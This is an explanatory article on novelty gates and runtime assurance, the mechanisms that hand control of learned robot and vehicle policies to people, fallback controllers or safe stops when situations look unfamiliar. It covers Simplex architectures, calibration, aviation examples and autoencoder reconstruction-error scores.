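# Handing control from learned robots and cars to humans or fallback controllers when a situation looks unfamiliar

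## What is a novelty gate?

A novelty gate is a safety mechanism for robots and self-driving vehicles that run on machine learning. While the machine works, a program computes a number that rises as the current situation becomes less like the training data. When the number exceeds a preset limit, control passes from the learned system to a person, to a simpler controller or to a routine that stops the machine. Sometimes the machine keeps driving and a person only makes a decision for it, such as which route to take.

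Researchers have published many such gates, mostly for robot arms and driving software, but companies seldom disclose what triggers a request for human help in their commercial vehicles. A driverless taxi may stop and contact its operator for reasons unrelated to a novelty score.

A policy is a learned model, usually a neural network, that maps what a robot or car senses to its actions. Many robot policies learn by imitation: people repeatedly guide a robot through a task, and training adjusts the network until its actions match theirs. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from start to success or failure. An input is out-of-distribution when it is unlike the model's training data.

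### Why a policy carries on regardless

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested vision-language-action policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands, on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of household tasks. One instruction was to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When they swapped the bottle for alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the arm went to the bottle's usual spot and grasped at air. Replacing the instruction with "fdsgfdsgsd" left the motion nearly unchanged.

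π0, a widely used policy from the company Physical Intelligence, succeeds in 92.3% of trials on the original tasks but in 0.0% when the objects start from other positions, according to *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026). Real robot arms have the same problem. In *LIBERO-VPro* (2026), success dropped severely when experimenters moved the target a short distance and put a different object in its old place.

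In *RageVLA*, Singh and Kanjilal (2026) rearranged the training demonstrations so that no object kept a fixed place. Their policy has an average success rate of 0.55 on tests with moved objects or changed tasks, compared with 0.00 to 0.11 for six earlier policies. Part of that gap arose because the policies received different instructions. When one older policy was re-run with matching instructions, its average on changed tasks rose from 0.01 to 0.26. The new policy still fails in nearly half of its attempts.

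These failures are dangerous because the policy's output looks the same as usual. Imitation learning trains a network to copy demonstrated actions but doesn't train it to predict whether an attempt will succeed. *CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) tested this on OpenVLA, a policy that assigns a probability to each possible action. Using those probabilities to rank successful rollouts above failed ones worked slightly worse than chance.

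Classifiers can also be overconfident on unfamiliar inputs for a mathematical reason. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf studied networks built from a very common unit, the ReLU, in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018). Such a network divides the space of inputs into regions and computes a linear function in each. Moving far enough from the data in almost any direction leads into a region that extends forever. Farther out in that region, the gap between the highest raw score and the others keeps growing, so the formula that turns scores into probabilities pushes the top answer towards 100%. In *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023), Rashid, Hacker and colleagues countered this by adding an extra class whose score outgrows all the others far from the data.

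The way the policy learned explains the salad dressing example better than the theorem does. A bottle moved by a hand's breadth is not "far away" in the sense of the proof. Many current policies also generate their motions by flow matching, which gives no ready estimate of how well the training data cover a situation.

### The score and the rule

Write *x* for the current input, *s(x)* for its novelty score and *τ* for the threshold. The gate is then one line:

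> hand over if *s(x)* > *τ*

The hard part is choosing *s*. A simple choice measures how far the current input's embedding is from those of the training data. An embedding is the list of numbers the network uses to represent an input internally. This works only if the network gives unfamiliar inputs embeddings that are far from those of familiar ones, which its training does not guarantee.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) attaches two small networks to the policy's image encoder. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to reproduce the first one's output on successful rollouts. The second network matches the first closely on familiar inputs and less well on unfamiliar ones, so the size of the mismatch is used as the novelty score. The method adds up the scores over a short window so that one odd camera frame does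 not set off the gate.

A failure predictor, unlike a novelty score, is trained to estimate how likely the policy is to fail or to deviate from what an expert would do. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026), for instance, trains its predictor on both successful and failed rollouts. The same one-line rule applies, with the predicted risk in place of *s(x)*. A novelty score needs no examples of failure, but it can trigger the gate over a new tablecloth that makes no difference to the task. A failure predictor can learn to ignore tablecloths, but it needs examples of failure, and collecting them on a real robot costs money and sometimes breaks things. It may also be no use for predicting kinds of failure absent from those examples. *VLAConf* (2026) keeps the two quantities separate within one system. It first measures closeness to successful demonstrations, then applies a correction, based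 on recorded outcomes, that turns this measure into a probability of success.

Novelty scores also differ in how many models they need. Some use an ensemble, which is a set of separately trained copies of the policy. The copies tend to agree on inputs similar to their training data and disagree on other inputs, so their disagreement can serve as a score. A single-model score comes from one trained model and its add-ons.

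The main reason to use one model instead of several copies is that it takes less time and energy. In *Decoupling Vision, Language, and Action for Efficient Multi-Task Robot Policies* (2026), π0.5, the successor of π0, ran at up to 9.7 calls a second on a workstation and used an estimated 31.7 joules per call. With five copies running one after another, that machine could run all five about twice a second, using nearly 160 joules each time. The arm would keep moving between calls because each call yields a short sequence of actions, but it would react later to anything new. Time and energy matter less for small policies. The same paper presents one that reaches 163 calls a second, so the machine could still run five copies of it over 30 times a second.

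Ensembles also require additional compute for training. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) examines whether the ensemble is necessary. Its single-policy score requires one pass over the training observations and one matrix factorization, while the ensemble requires training and running a second policy.

### Who takes over

Control, or the decision, can go to a person in the vehicle, a person elsewhere, a fallback controller, or a safe stop. For road vehicles, the choice depends heavily on the level of automation, as set out in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard that defines terms like "Level 4".

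At Level 0 the human does all the driving. At Levels 1 and 2 the car helps with speed or steering or both, and the driver supervises throughout. At Level 3 the system does all the driving under certain conditions, and a person must stay ready to take over. When the system cannot continue, it issues a takeover request and keeps driving for "at least several seconds". A Level 4 vehicle must be able to reach safety without help. Level 5 is the same, but with no limits on where and when the vehicle can drive.

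The technical term for "safety" here is the minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the vehicle cannot or should not continue its trip. The car may stop on the hard shoulder or in its current lane. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020), a vocabulary entry from the British standards body, lists a driver's failure to respond to a takeover request among the reasons for such a stop.

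International rules are starting to cover this. A UN forum approved the first global regulations for automated driving systems in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One legal step remains. Under a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, the draft Regulation No. 185 counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object.

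The SAE standard calls for a fallback after a relevant system failure or when the vehicle leaves its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds and weather for which the manufacturer designed the system. A novelty gate hands over control when a situation looks unfamiliar, even if neither of these has happened. For example, a car might encounter a sofa on an approved road on a clear day. Every part of the car works and the car is inside its domain, but the policy's training data may have contained nothing like the sofa.

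A remote person usually gives the vehicle information or advice without steering it, which the industry calls remote assistance. The vehicle therefore needs a safe action to take while it waits for an answer. A fallback controller can keep a machine under control without any human. It is simpler than the policy, and engineers can often verify it in advance. *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025) describes an automatic response for robots that escalates in three steps. The robot pauses, then shifts its position slightly, then resets to a state from which earlier attempts succeeded.

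Stopping is not always simple. A robot holding a full mug, for example, cannot just switch off. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, points out that setting down a carried mug requires a suitable surface and a clear path to it, and that the task remains unfinished afterwards.

### Ten runs and their scores

Suppose a robot arm puts glasses on a shelf, with 20 seconds for each attempt. The threshold is 0.5. The figures are invented.

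| Run | Outcome | Highest score | Gate fires at | Glass breaks at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | 0.10 | – | – |
| 2 | success | 0.15 | – | – |
| 3 | success | 0.20 | – | – |
| 4 | success | 0.30 | – | – |
| 5 | success | 0.35 | – | – |
| 6 | success (new tablecloth) | 0.70 | 5 s | – |
| 7 | failure (wet glass slips) | 0.25 | – | 10 s |
| 8 | failure | 0.60 | 12 s | 13 s |
| 9 | failure | 0.80 | 6 s | 14 s |
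| 10 | failure | 0.90 | 3 s | 9 s |

The detection rate is the share of failures for which the gate fires, here three of four, or 75%. The false alarm rate is the share of successes for which it fires, here one of six, or about 17%. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both rates. At 0.22 the gate catches every failure but also interrupts half the successes, while at 0.75 it interrupts no successes but misses half the failures.

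AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the score separates failures from successes without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly picked failure scores higher than a randomly picked success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The four failures and six successes in the table form 24 pairs. Runs 9 and 10 scored higher than all six successes, run 8 higher than five and run 7 higher than three. That makes 20 of 24 pairs, or an AUROC of 0.83. The action probabilities in Godwin's test had an AUROC of 0.45. Further training on successful and failed rollouts raised it to 0.73, though the policy's average success rate fell from 58% to 55%.

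Detection time is how far into a failing rollout the gate first fires. In the table, the average over detected failures is 7 seconds, or 0.35 of the time limit. Detection time means little without the false alarm rate, because a gate that fires at the start of every run has a perfect detection time. Römer and colleagues' results on real and simulated tasks show the tradeoff between early detection and false alarms. When their gate fired only if both the novelty score and a measure of the policy's indecision were high, it caught 91% of failures, on average 30% of the way into the allotted time, with false alarms in 35% of successful rollouts. When it fired if either one was high, it caught practically all failures almost at once, but it also interrupted 95% of successful rollouts.

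### When a gate helps

A gate improves on letting the policy run only if four conditions hold together:

1. The score rises before the failure.
2. The threshold separates failures from ordinary runs.
3. Detection, handover and recovery together take less time than remains before harm.
4. The receiver does better than the policy would have done.

Run 7 breaks the first condition because the glass slipped even though the scene was familiar. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports a similar blind spot in a monitor on a physical robot. In a task with cups, the monitor caught 8 of 14 failures with one false alarm, but it missed all four attempts that went wrong at the first cup, which ended before the robot reached any state the monitor had learned. The AUROC was 0.70, but with so few attempts the interval ran from 0.49 to 0.90, which doesn't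 quite rule out guessing.

Separating failures from successes gets harder when failures are rare. If one run in a hundred fails, a gate with the toy gate's rates would catch seven or eight of the ten failures in 1,000 runs and raise 165 false alarms. Calibration on held-out runs can cap the false alarm rate, but it does not make the score better at telling failures from successes.

Time is where a good detection rate can mislead. Count from the moment when things start to go wrong:

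> *t*(detect) + *t*(hand over) + *t*(recover) < *t*(harm)

If handover and recovery take four seconds in the toy example, the alarm in run 8 comes three seconds too late, and the gate can save at most two glasses even though it detected three failures. The time available depends on the kind of failure. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) distinguishes erratic motion, which may end in a collision and needs a fast alarm, from stalling or drifting without progress, for which a slower check is enough.

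Of the conditions for a useful gate, evaluations of scores most easily leave out the receiver, because a score can be tested on recorded rollouts with nobody there to take over. *RESCUE* (2026) accounts for the receiver by comparing different interventions during a rollout and working out whether acting on the alarms lowers the expected cost of finishing the task, given how common failures are and what each intervention costs. A needless handover to a slow or badly placed receiver can turn out worse than leaving the policy in control. The receiver may also share the policy's weakness. For example, a fallback controller that relies on the same dirty camera can fail just when the gate hands it control.

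## How does a verified fallback controller take over?

The usual way to time a handover to a fallback controller comes from the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues designed for control software that nobody could fully verify. Simplex predicts where the machine will be a moment from now and checks whether the fallback controller could still take over safely from there, without using a novelty score.

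### The Simplex rule

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes the three parts of a Simplex system. The advanced controller, which in a modern robot is the learned policy, does the task well but has no proof of safety. The baseline controller is the verified fallback. The decision module selects which controller's command goes to the motors.

The proof for the fallback covers only certain starting states, which together form the recoverable region *R*. Write *f(s, a)* for the state that follows when the machine takes action *a* in state *s*, and *β(s)* for the fallback's action in state *s*. *R* is then the largest set of states that meets two conditions:

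- no state in *R* is unsafe;
- if *s* is in *R*, then *f(s, β(s))* is also in *R*.

A fallback that takes over inside *R* therefore keeps the machine inside *R* for good. The decision module's rule follows from this:

> switch to the fallback if *f(s, a)* is outside *R*, where *a* is the policy's next action

The machine never carries out the action that triggers the switch. The module can apply the rule by simulating one step ahead. If the machine's response is uncertain, the module can compute every state the machine might reach in that step and switch to the fallback controller if any of them lies outside *R*.

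A machine can be safe at present but already unable to avoid a crash, so checking only its present safety would not be enough. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but which no brakes could stop in time.

Suppose a car drives at 10 m/s towards an obstacle, and its fallback brakes at 5 m/s². The braking distance is *v*²/(2*a*), which is 100/10, or 10 m. The decision module runs every 0.1 s, and the car covers another 1 m between checks, so the module must switch to the fallback at least about 11 m before the obstacle. If it lets the policy continue at 10.9 m, only 9.9 m remain at the next check, which is less than the braking distance. At 20 m/s, the same calculation gives 42 m.

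The 11 m figure assumes that the policy holds the car's speed constant. If the policy instead accelerated at 5 m/s² during that tenth of a second, the car would reach 10.5 m/s and the distance would rise to about 12 m. A decision module that has no information about what the policy will do next has to allow for the longer distance.

In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues proved a general version of the rule, using a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. Their version accounts for the delay between checks and treats the policy as a black box. To use it, engineers must show that the machine starts safe, that the policy cannot cause harm between two checks, and that the fallback can handle any state in which it might receive control. One of their examples is a drone that follows another drone and brakes if it gets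 too close. While working on the proof, they found that it required the time between checks to be no longer than the follower takes to brake from its highest speed to its lowest.

### Giving control back

In the original Simplex design, the policy stays off until a person turns it on again, which is inconvenient when a robot has a task to finish. Phan and colleagues' Neural Simplex design retrains the policy while it is off and returns control to it automatically.

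If control returned as soon as the danger passed, the two controllers might swap back and forth. Neural Simplex therefore sets a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it away. In one simulation, a small rover drives at up to 0.8 m/s between round obstacles. At full speed, the fallback takes over if the next step would bring the nearest obstacle within 0.41 m. The policy gets control back only when that distance is at least 0.81 m.

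While the fallback drives, the policy keeps proposing actions, which go to a simulator instead of the motors. Any action that would have taken the system out of the recoverable region receives a large penalty, and the policy trains on the result. In a separate test with an inverted pendulum, Phan and colleagues replaced the policy's bad actions with safe ones during training, so that it learned only from safe actions. That policy proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs, while policies that trained on their own bad actions, with penalties, proposed none.

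In 10,000 runs of the rover, the fallback took over in 456, which allowed about 71,000 training updates. The researchers then tested the policy alone, from 1,000 starting points:

| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed an unrecoverable action | 100 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 22 |
| Reached the target | 865 | 970 |

The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so the gain may be smaller on a new course. A second simulation used an artificial pancreas, a device that delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Its deliberately undertrained policy reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs at first, and in none after 61 updates.

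### Checking the plan instead of the controller

Simplex needs a fallback with a proof, and for many machines nobody knows how to produce one. Engineers have standard methods when the equations of motion are linear, but no direct method when they are not. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, avoid the problem by checking each of the fallback's plans during operation. At every step:

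1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The fallback extends it into a complete plan that starts with this action and ends in something the machine can safely do forever, such as standing still.
3. The decision module simulates the whole plan. If the plan is safe, the module stores it and the machine carries out the first action.
4. If the plan is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the machine carries out the next action of the plan already in storage.

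The machine starts with a safe plan in storage, and the module only replaces a safe plan with another safe plan. This proves that the machine always has a safe plan to follow, even if both controllers are faulty. The policy gets control back as soon as a new plan passes the check.

Mehmood and colleagues tested this on simulated F-16 aircraft that fly towards each other across a circle. The fallback used neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system that had mostly been analysed with only two aircraft at a time. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them pass within 175 feet of each other. Black-Box Simplex, with a required separation of 1,500 feet, kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but kept the aircraft farther apart than necessary, at 5,342 feet. Black-Box Simplex let them come within 1,600 feet of each other and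 fly much straighter. With 15 aircraft, it kept them at least 1,500.5 feet apart, and without being programmed to, they fell into a pattern like a roundabout.

Half a foot is a very thin margin, and it was enough because the module predicted each flight with the same F-16 model used in the simulation. Real aircraft meet gusts, and models of them are imperfect. In another test, with seven simulated robots, the module allowed for such errors by computing every position each robot might reach, which took about two milliseconds. However, the robots' equations were linear, and the calculation is much harder for aircraft.

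The F-16 simulator may also be too slow for large groups of aircraft. On a laptop, it ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. Simulating 15 aircraft one after another would run at less than four times real time, and the module must check a new plan every two seconds. A group of that size would probably need parallel processors or a simpler model.

### When the camera network is wrong

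All of these rules assume that the decision module has the machine's true state, as Phan and colleagues state explicitly. This assumption can fail if a neural network estimates the state from camera images. In the earlier example of the car at 10 m/s, if the network reports that an obstacle is 20 m away when it is really 9 m away, the module applies its rule correctly but still lets the car drive on.

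A novelty score can help, because the network's estimates may be wrong when images are unfamiliar. But a fallback controller that must work without the camera may have no safe option. For example, a drone that loses track of its position above a busy road should not simply land.

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, address both difficulties. MPC stands for model predictive control, a method that plans a short sequence of actions, carries out the first one and then plans again. Engineers make two choices before the machine starts. They set a limit on how wrong the camera network's estimates may be, and anything beyond it counts as a perception fault. They also choose a recovery set, which contains states where the machine can stay safe without the camera. For a drone, this might be sitting in a field with the motors off. The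 machine then repeats these steps:

1. It computes two plans that share the same first action. The normal plan uses the camera and pursues the task.
2. The fallback plan must reach the recovery set without the camera. It has to work for every true position that the error limit allows, and for every disturbance the engineers expect, such as wind.
3. The machine carries out the shared first action.
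4. It computes an anomaly signal, which is a novelty score for the latest image. If the signal is low, it plans again.
5. If the signal is too high, the machine ignores the new estimate and follows the rest of the fallback plan from the previous step. Once in the recovery set, it stays there.

The shared first action keeps the fallback plan usable. Whether or not the alarm goes off, the machine has already completed the first step of a plan that ends somewhere safe, and it computed that plan while the camera was still reliable.

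Planning this way changes how the machine behaves even when nothing goes wrong. In one simulation, a drone that must cross a road but never land on it slows down beforehand and crosses only once it has a plan for landing on the far side. A comparison drone, which looks for a landing plan only after its camera fails, crashes onto the road. Both simulations used a perfect fault detector, so they test the planning but not the novelty score.

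### Taxiing in the rain

Sinha and colleagues tested the complete system, including the score, in a realistic flight simulator. As an aircraft taxis down a runway, a neural network estimates its heading and distance from the centre line from camera images. The network was trained on 40,000 images, all from clear mornings. Each run begins in clear weather, but rain, snow or darkness may then reduce visibility. The aircraft must stay within 6 m of the centre line, and its fallback is to brake to a stop. An estimate that is off by more than 1.3 m or 7 degrees counts as a perception fault.

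The anomaly signal is the reconstruction error of a second network, which measures how badly that network redraws the camera image. To set the threshold, the researchers recorded 100 simulated calibration runs in which they knew the aircraft's true position. They noted the signal's value at the first fault in each run and chose a threshold that nearly all of these values exceed.

Here calibration caps the share of faults that the alarm misses or catches too late, instead of the false alarm rate. If *n* calibration runs contained a fault and *δ* is the risk the engineers choose, that share is at most

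> *δ* + 1/(*n* + 1)

Limiting the total share of missed faults to 5% requires at least 20 recorded faults. The limit holds only if the weather in service follows the same pattern as in the calibration runs. If it differs, the share of missed faults could exceed 5% by an amount that engineers usually cannot calculate.

In 900 test runs, the share of missed faults stayed below the limit at every setting the researchers tried. Even with the limit at 5%, the system almost never stopped the aircraft in runs without a perception fault. With the limit at 10%, no aircraft left the runway.

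More than 80% of the runs that the system stopped would otherwise have ended in failure. The other stops were unnecessary because the aircraft would have stayed on the runway. The near-zero false alarm rate excludes these stops because it covers only runs in which the camera network never exceeded its error limit. The system also cannot resume after stopping, so an aircraft that halts because of a brief shower stays there until someone restarts it.

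### Runtime assurance in aviation

Aviation engineers call this family of methods runtime assurance. In an early success, the fallback system took over from a human pilot rather than a neural network. In May 2016, a student flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a hard turn, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then took over, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

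As Hobbs and colleagues explain, Auto GCAS keeps predicting the path of that one manoeuvre and starts it when the path, plus a safety margin, would touch the terrain. Its designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering, because of false alarms. One pilot told researchers that a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground and recovered when they felt they had to. From the results, the designers decided that a recovery counts as a nuisance if it starts more than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

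Runtime assurance is attractive for neural networks because the normal approval process barely works for them. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, requires developers to show that a program does what its requirements state and nothing else. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, points out that nothing in a network's code can be traced back to a requirement. Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap*, similarly call such networks "difficult or impossible to certify" under the US military's airworthiness criteria.

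The standards body ASTM sets out another approach in F3269, first published in 2017. The network remains unapproved, but a separately certified conventional monitor watches it and switches to an approved fallback when necessary. NASA has also published guidance on this approach, known as runtime assurance, and tested it in flight. Ancel (2024) describes drones with monitoring that ran independently of the unapproved autopilot. Their emergency manoeuvres could start automatically or at a pilot's command.

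The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has listed what developers should demonstrate for systems with machine learning. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) works from that list and extends the ASTM design. The system has two camera networks that are accurate in different parts of the runway. If the active network performs badly, the monitor first tries the other one and turns to the fallback controller only if neither is good enough. The switch can blend from one controller to the next, because an abrupt change might damage the aircraft.

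Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, built a demonstration on Boeing's experimental taxiing software in a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. A network finds the centre line in camera images. Three conventional monitors independently estimate the aircraft's position, one from GPS, one from simple edge detection in the camera image and one from motion sensors. The system uses whichever monitor is most reliable at the time and commands NORMAL, SLOW or HALT. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate, which avoids some needless stops on the runway.

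The demonstration also has a novelty check, which tests whether the camera image resembles the training data. Unusually, this check helps determine when the network can regain control, while the conventional monitors determine when to intervene. This makes an error in the novelty check less dangerous, because the other monitors can intervene again. Cofer shows the system keeping aircraft safe with deliberately poor networks, such as one trained only on morning images that had to steer at four in the afternoon. These are single examples, with no failure rates.

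### Is the safety system any easier to verify?

Cofer questions whether engineers can build monitors and fallbacks that are simpler to verify than the network. If they cannot, runtime assurance only shifts the verification problem from the network to those components.

The physical side of the task can often be verified without analyzing the learned controller. The braking rule is one line of arithmetic, and it stays the same however large the network grows. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers need not repeat the verification when they change the main controller, which is useful for networks that developers retrain often. Slagel and colleagues' proof has the same advantage because it does not depend on what is inside the policy.

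Perception is harder to supervise. The Collins monitors work because GPS and edge detection can find a painted line without machine learning. Hobbs and colleagues themselves advise against runtime assurance where a simple controller could do the job alone. Cofer justifies the network by its accuracy and efficiency, while the monitors only need to be good enough to catch dangerous errors. This is reasonable on a runway, but no simple program can recognise a child behind a parked van well enough to supervise a car's network.

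Where no conventional check exists, the monitor has to be a learned novelty score, and the best available guarantee is statistical. Sinha and colleagues' guarantee limits the share of faults missed however poor the score is, though a poor score leads to more needless stops. That limit is too high for the most serious failures. If the camera network has a fault once in 1,000 flight hours and the alarm misses 5% of faults, one fault goes undetected every 20,000 hours, whereas commercial aviation standards allow about one such failure in a billion flight hours. Recording more faults would lower the limit only slowly, since a limit of one missed fault in a million requires about a million recorded examples.

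Checking the network directly does not yet remove the need for a fallback controller. In later work, Cofer (2023) reports on a verification tool that examined a small collision-avoidance network. The tool confirmed that the network turns away from a nearby aircraft flying in the same direction, but found that it fails to turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. Knowing this before a flight is useful, but the aircraft still needs a fallback to take over when that case arises.

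### When stopping is not safe

Many of these fallbacks end in a stop, but some machines cannot stop. An aeroplane in flight can circle instead, and a spacecraft can move to an orbit that stays clear of other spacecraft. In Mehmood and colleagues' tests, each F-16 started with a stored plan to fly in circles forever. These alternatives allow more time, but fuel runs out, so someone eventually has to resolve the situation.

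In other cases the machine can stop, but stopping does not undo what it has already done. The fallback for the artificial pancreas turns off the insulin pump but cannot remove insulin already in the body. The decision module therefore has to intervene before a dangerous dose, while the patient's blood sugar may still look normal.

A car can usually stop, but stopping is sometimes dangerous. A car that halts in a fast lane may be hit from behind, and stopped robotaxis have blocked roads. The braking calculation above treats any stop before the obstacle as safe because it includes no other objects. To account for the vehicle behind, engineers would have to add its position and speed to the state, and the car would need reliable estimates of both.

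## Can reconstruction error show that a scene is unfamiliar?

In Sinha and colleagues' taxiing test, the alarm that stopped the aircraft came from a network that reconstructs each camera image. A poor reconstruction suggests the scene is unlike the training data. Robotics researchers have used this idea since the early 1990s.

The network is an autoencoder. Its encoder compresses an image into a code, a list of far fewer numbers than the image has pixels, and its decoder rebuilds the image from the code. Training adjusts both parts until the rebuilt images match the training images as closely as possible. Because the code is so small, the network cannot pass the image through unchanged. It has to rely on regularities in the training images, such as where the edge of the road usually runs, and its reconstructions tend to get worse when an image lacks them.

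The novelty score is the average squared difference between the image and its copy. For an image *x* with *N* pixels and a copy *x′*:

> *s(x)* = (1/*N*) · Σ (*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*)²

Suppose an image has only four pixels, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). All the training images show smooth grey road, and the autoencoder's code is a single number. The best the autoencoder can do is store the average brightness and assign that value to all four pixels.

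| Image | Pixels | Copy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey road | 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.55 four times | 0.0025 |
| Striped barrier | 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.5 four times | 0.16 |
| White wall | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 four times | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.01, the barrier triggers the gate but the white wall does not. Although no training image was white, the wall is easy to reconstruct because one number is enough to describe it. A real autoencoder might reconstruct it less accurately, but the same problem appears in experiments with real images.

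### ALVINN's second output

Pomerleau (1992), in *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation*, applied the idea to ALVINN, a small network that steered a test vehicle from camera images of 30 by 32 pixels. ALVINN learned by copying a person who drove for about three minutes over a quarter to half a mile of road. Pomerleau added a second set of outputs that reconstructed the camera image, so the same internal units had to support both steering and reconstruction.

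The score was one minus the correlation between the image and its copy. Pomerleau preferred correlation to squared difference because correlation ignores overall brightness and contrast, which can change while the road stays familiar.

In one test, the vehicle followed a single-lane path that became a two-lane street, which was not in the network's training data. The score had a correlation of 0.92 with the steering error, measured against a person's steering. However, the test covered only one quarter-mile stretch, and much of the correlation may come from the single change between a familiar and an unfamiliar road.

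The vehicle drove faster when the score was low. It could also run several networks at once, each trained on a different type of road, and steer with the one that had the lowest score. If every network's score was high, none suited the road. This way, the vehicle drove on one-, two- and four-lane roads at up to 30 miles per hour.

Pomerleau attributed the success to the network's small size and its narrow range of training situations. He also warned that reconstructing the whole image forces a network to encode details irrelevant to steering. This did no harm in his tests, but it became a problem when researchers tried more varied scenes.

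### A robot that slows down in new places

Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, built a complete gate around an autoencoder. Their robot had to drive fast through unmapped places. Most planners for this task keep the robot within the space it has already observed, so it has to slow down at every blind corner. A robot with experience of similar buildings could go faster by estimating what probably lies around the corner.

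Learning what whole maps look like would be very hard. An earlier paper, *Bayesian Learning for Safe High-Speed Navigation in Unknown Environments*, proposed learning only the probability of a collision, which is a much smaller problem. In Richter's thesis, *Autonomous navigation in unknown environments using machine learning* (2017), this estimate replaces the planner's usual safety rule and lets the vehicle drive without collisions at up to twice the speed it could reach with conventional planners.

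The version with the autoencoder works directly from camera images:

1. A neural network, the collision predictor, estimates how likely the robot's possible actions are to end in a collision.
2. The autoencoder redraws the current image, and the program computes the error.
3. If the error is below the threshold, the planner relies on the collision predictor.
4. If the error is above it, the robot ignores the predictor and returns to a cautious prior behaviour, which is safe without any training.

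According to *Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning* (Chen, Yoon and Shao, 2019), Richter and Roy set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the training errors, so 1% of the training images exceed it. New images from a familiar place will probably exceed it a little more often, because autoencoders usually reconstruct their training images best.

At ten images a second, a 1% false-alarm rate would mean one about every ten seconds if the alarms were evenly spread. A robot that stopped each time would be of little use. Richter and Roy's robot can tolerate false alarms better because it responds by driving more cautiously until the score drops.

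In familiar types of environment, the robot drove 50% faster than a safe baseline that did not use the network. In unfamiliar ones it lost this advantage but kept moving and recorded new training images, which it labelled without human help. Retraining on these images helps the autoencoder redraw such places more accurately, so their scores fall below the threshold. It also gives the collision predictor examples from them. According to Richter, the system can even start untrained, driving cautiously everywhere at first and speeding up as more types of environment become familiar.

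The two networks may not learn at the same rate. A few images of a new corridor might be enough for the autoencoder to reconstruct it well, but too few for the predictor to learn where collisions happen. The gate would then switch to the predictor too early.

Richter and Roy tested the system with a model car in hallways, which look much alike. They expected pixel error to fail on more varied images, such as those from real roads.

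### Predicting crashes in a simulator

Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested reconstruction error on simulated roads. Their tool, SelfOracle, monitored three networks that had learned to steer by imitating human drivers, including NVIDIA's DAVE-2. The networks and SelfOracle's autoencoders trained on images from normal daytime driving. In 72 simulations on three tracks, the cars drove in normal conditions or in darkness, rain, snow, fog or a combination of these. SelfOracle had to predict when a car would hit something or leave the road.

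SelfOracle averages the error over recent frames. To set the threshold, it fits a gamma distribution, a curve for positive numbers with a long upper tail, to the errors from normal driving. The threshold is the value that only 5% or 1% of normal errors should exceed. For DAVE-2, the fitted curve gives thresholds of about 1.5 and 1.7 times the average error.

The results below are for a variational autoencoder, whose encoder outputs a range for each number in the code instead of a single value.

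| Intended false alarm rate | Crashes and exits predicted | False alarms, normal conditions | False alarms, changed conditions | Correct alarms, changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 4.6% | 11.9% | 28% |
| 1% | 56% | 0.2% | 5.2% | 32% |

These rates are per stretch of about three seconds, not per rollout. An hour contains 1,200 such stretches, so the 5% setting would produce roughly one false alarm a minute even in normal conditions. The 1% setting would produce two or three an hour, but it misses nearly half of the crashes. In bad weather, around seven in ten alarms were false at either setting.

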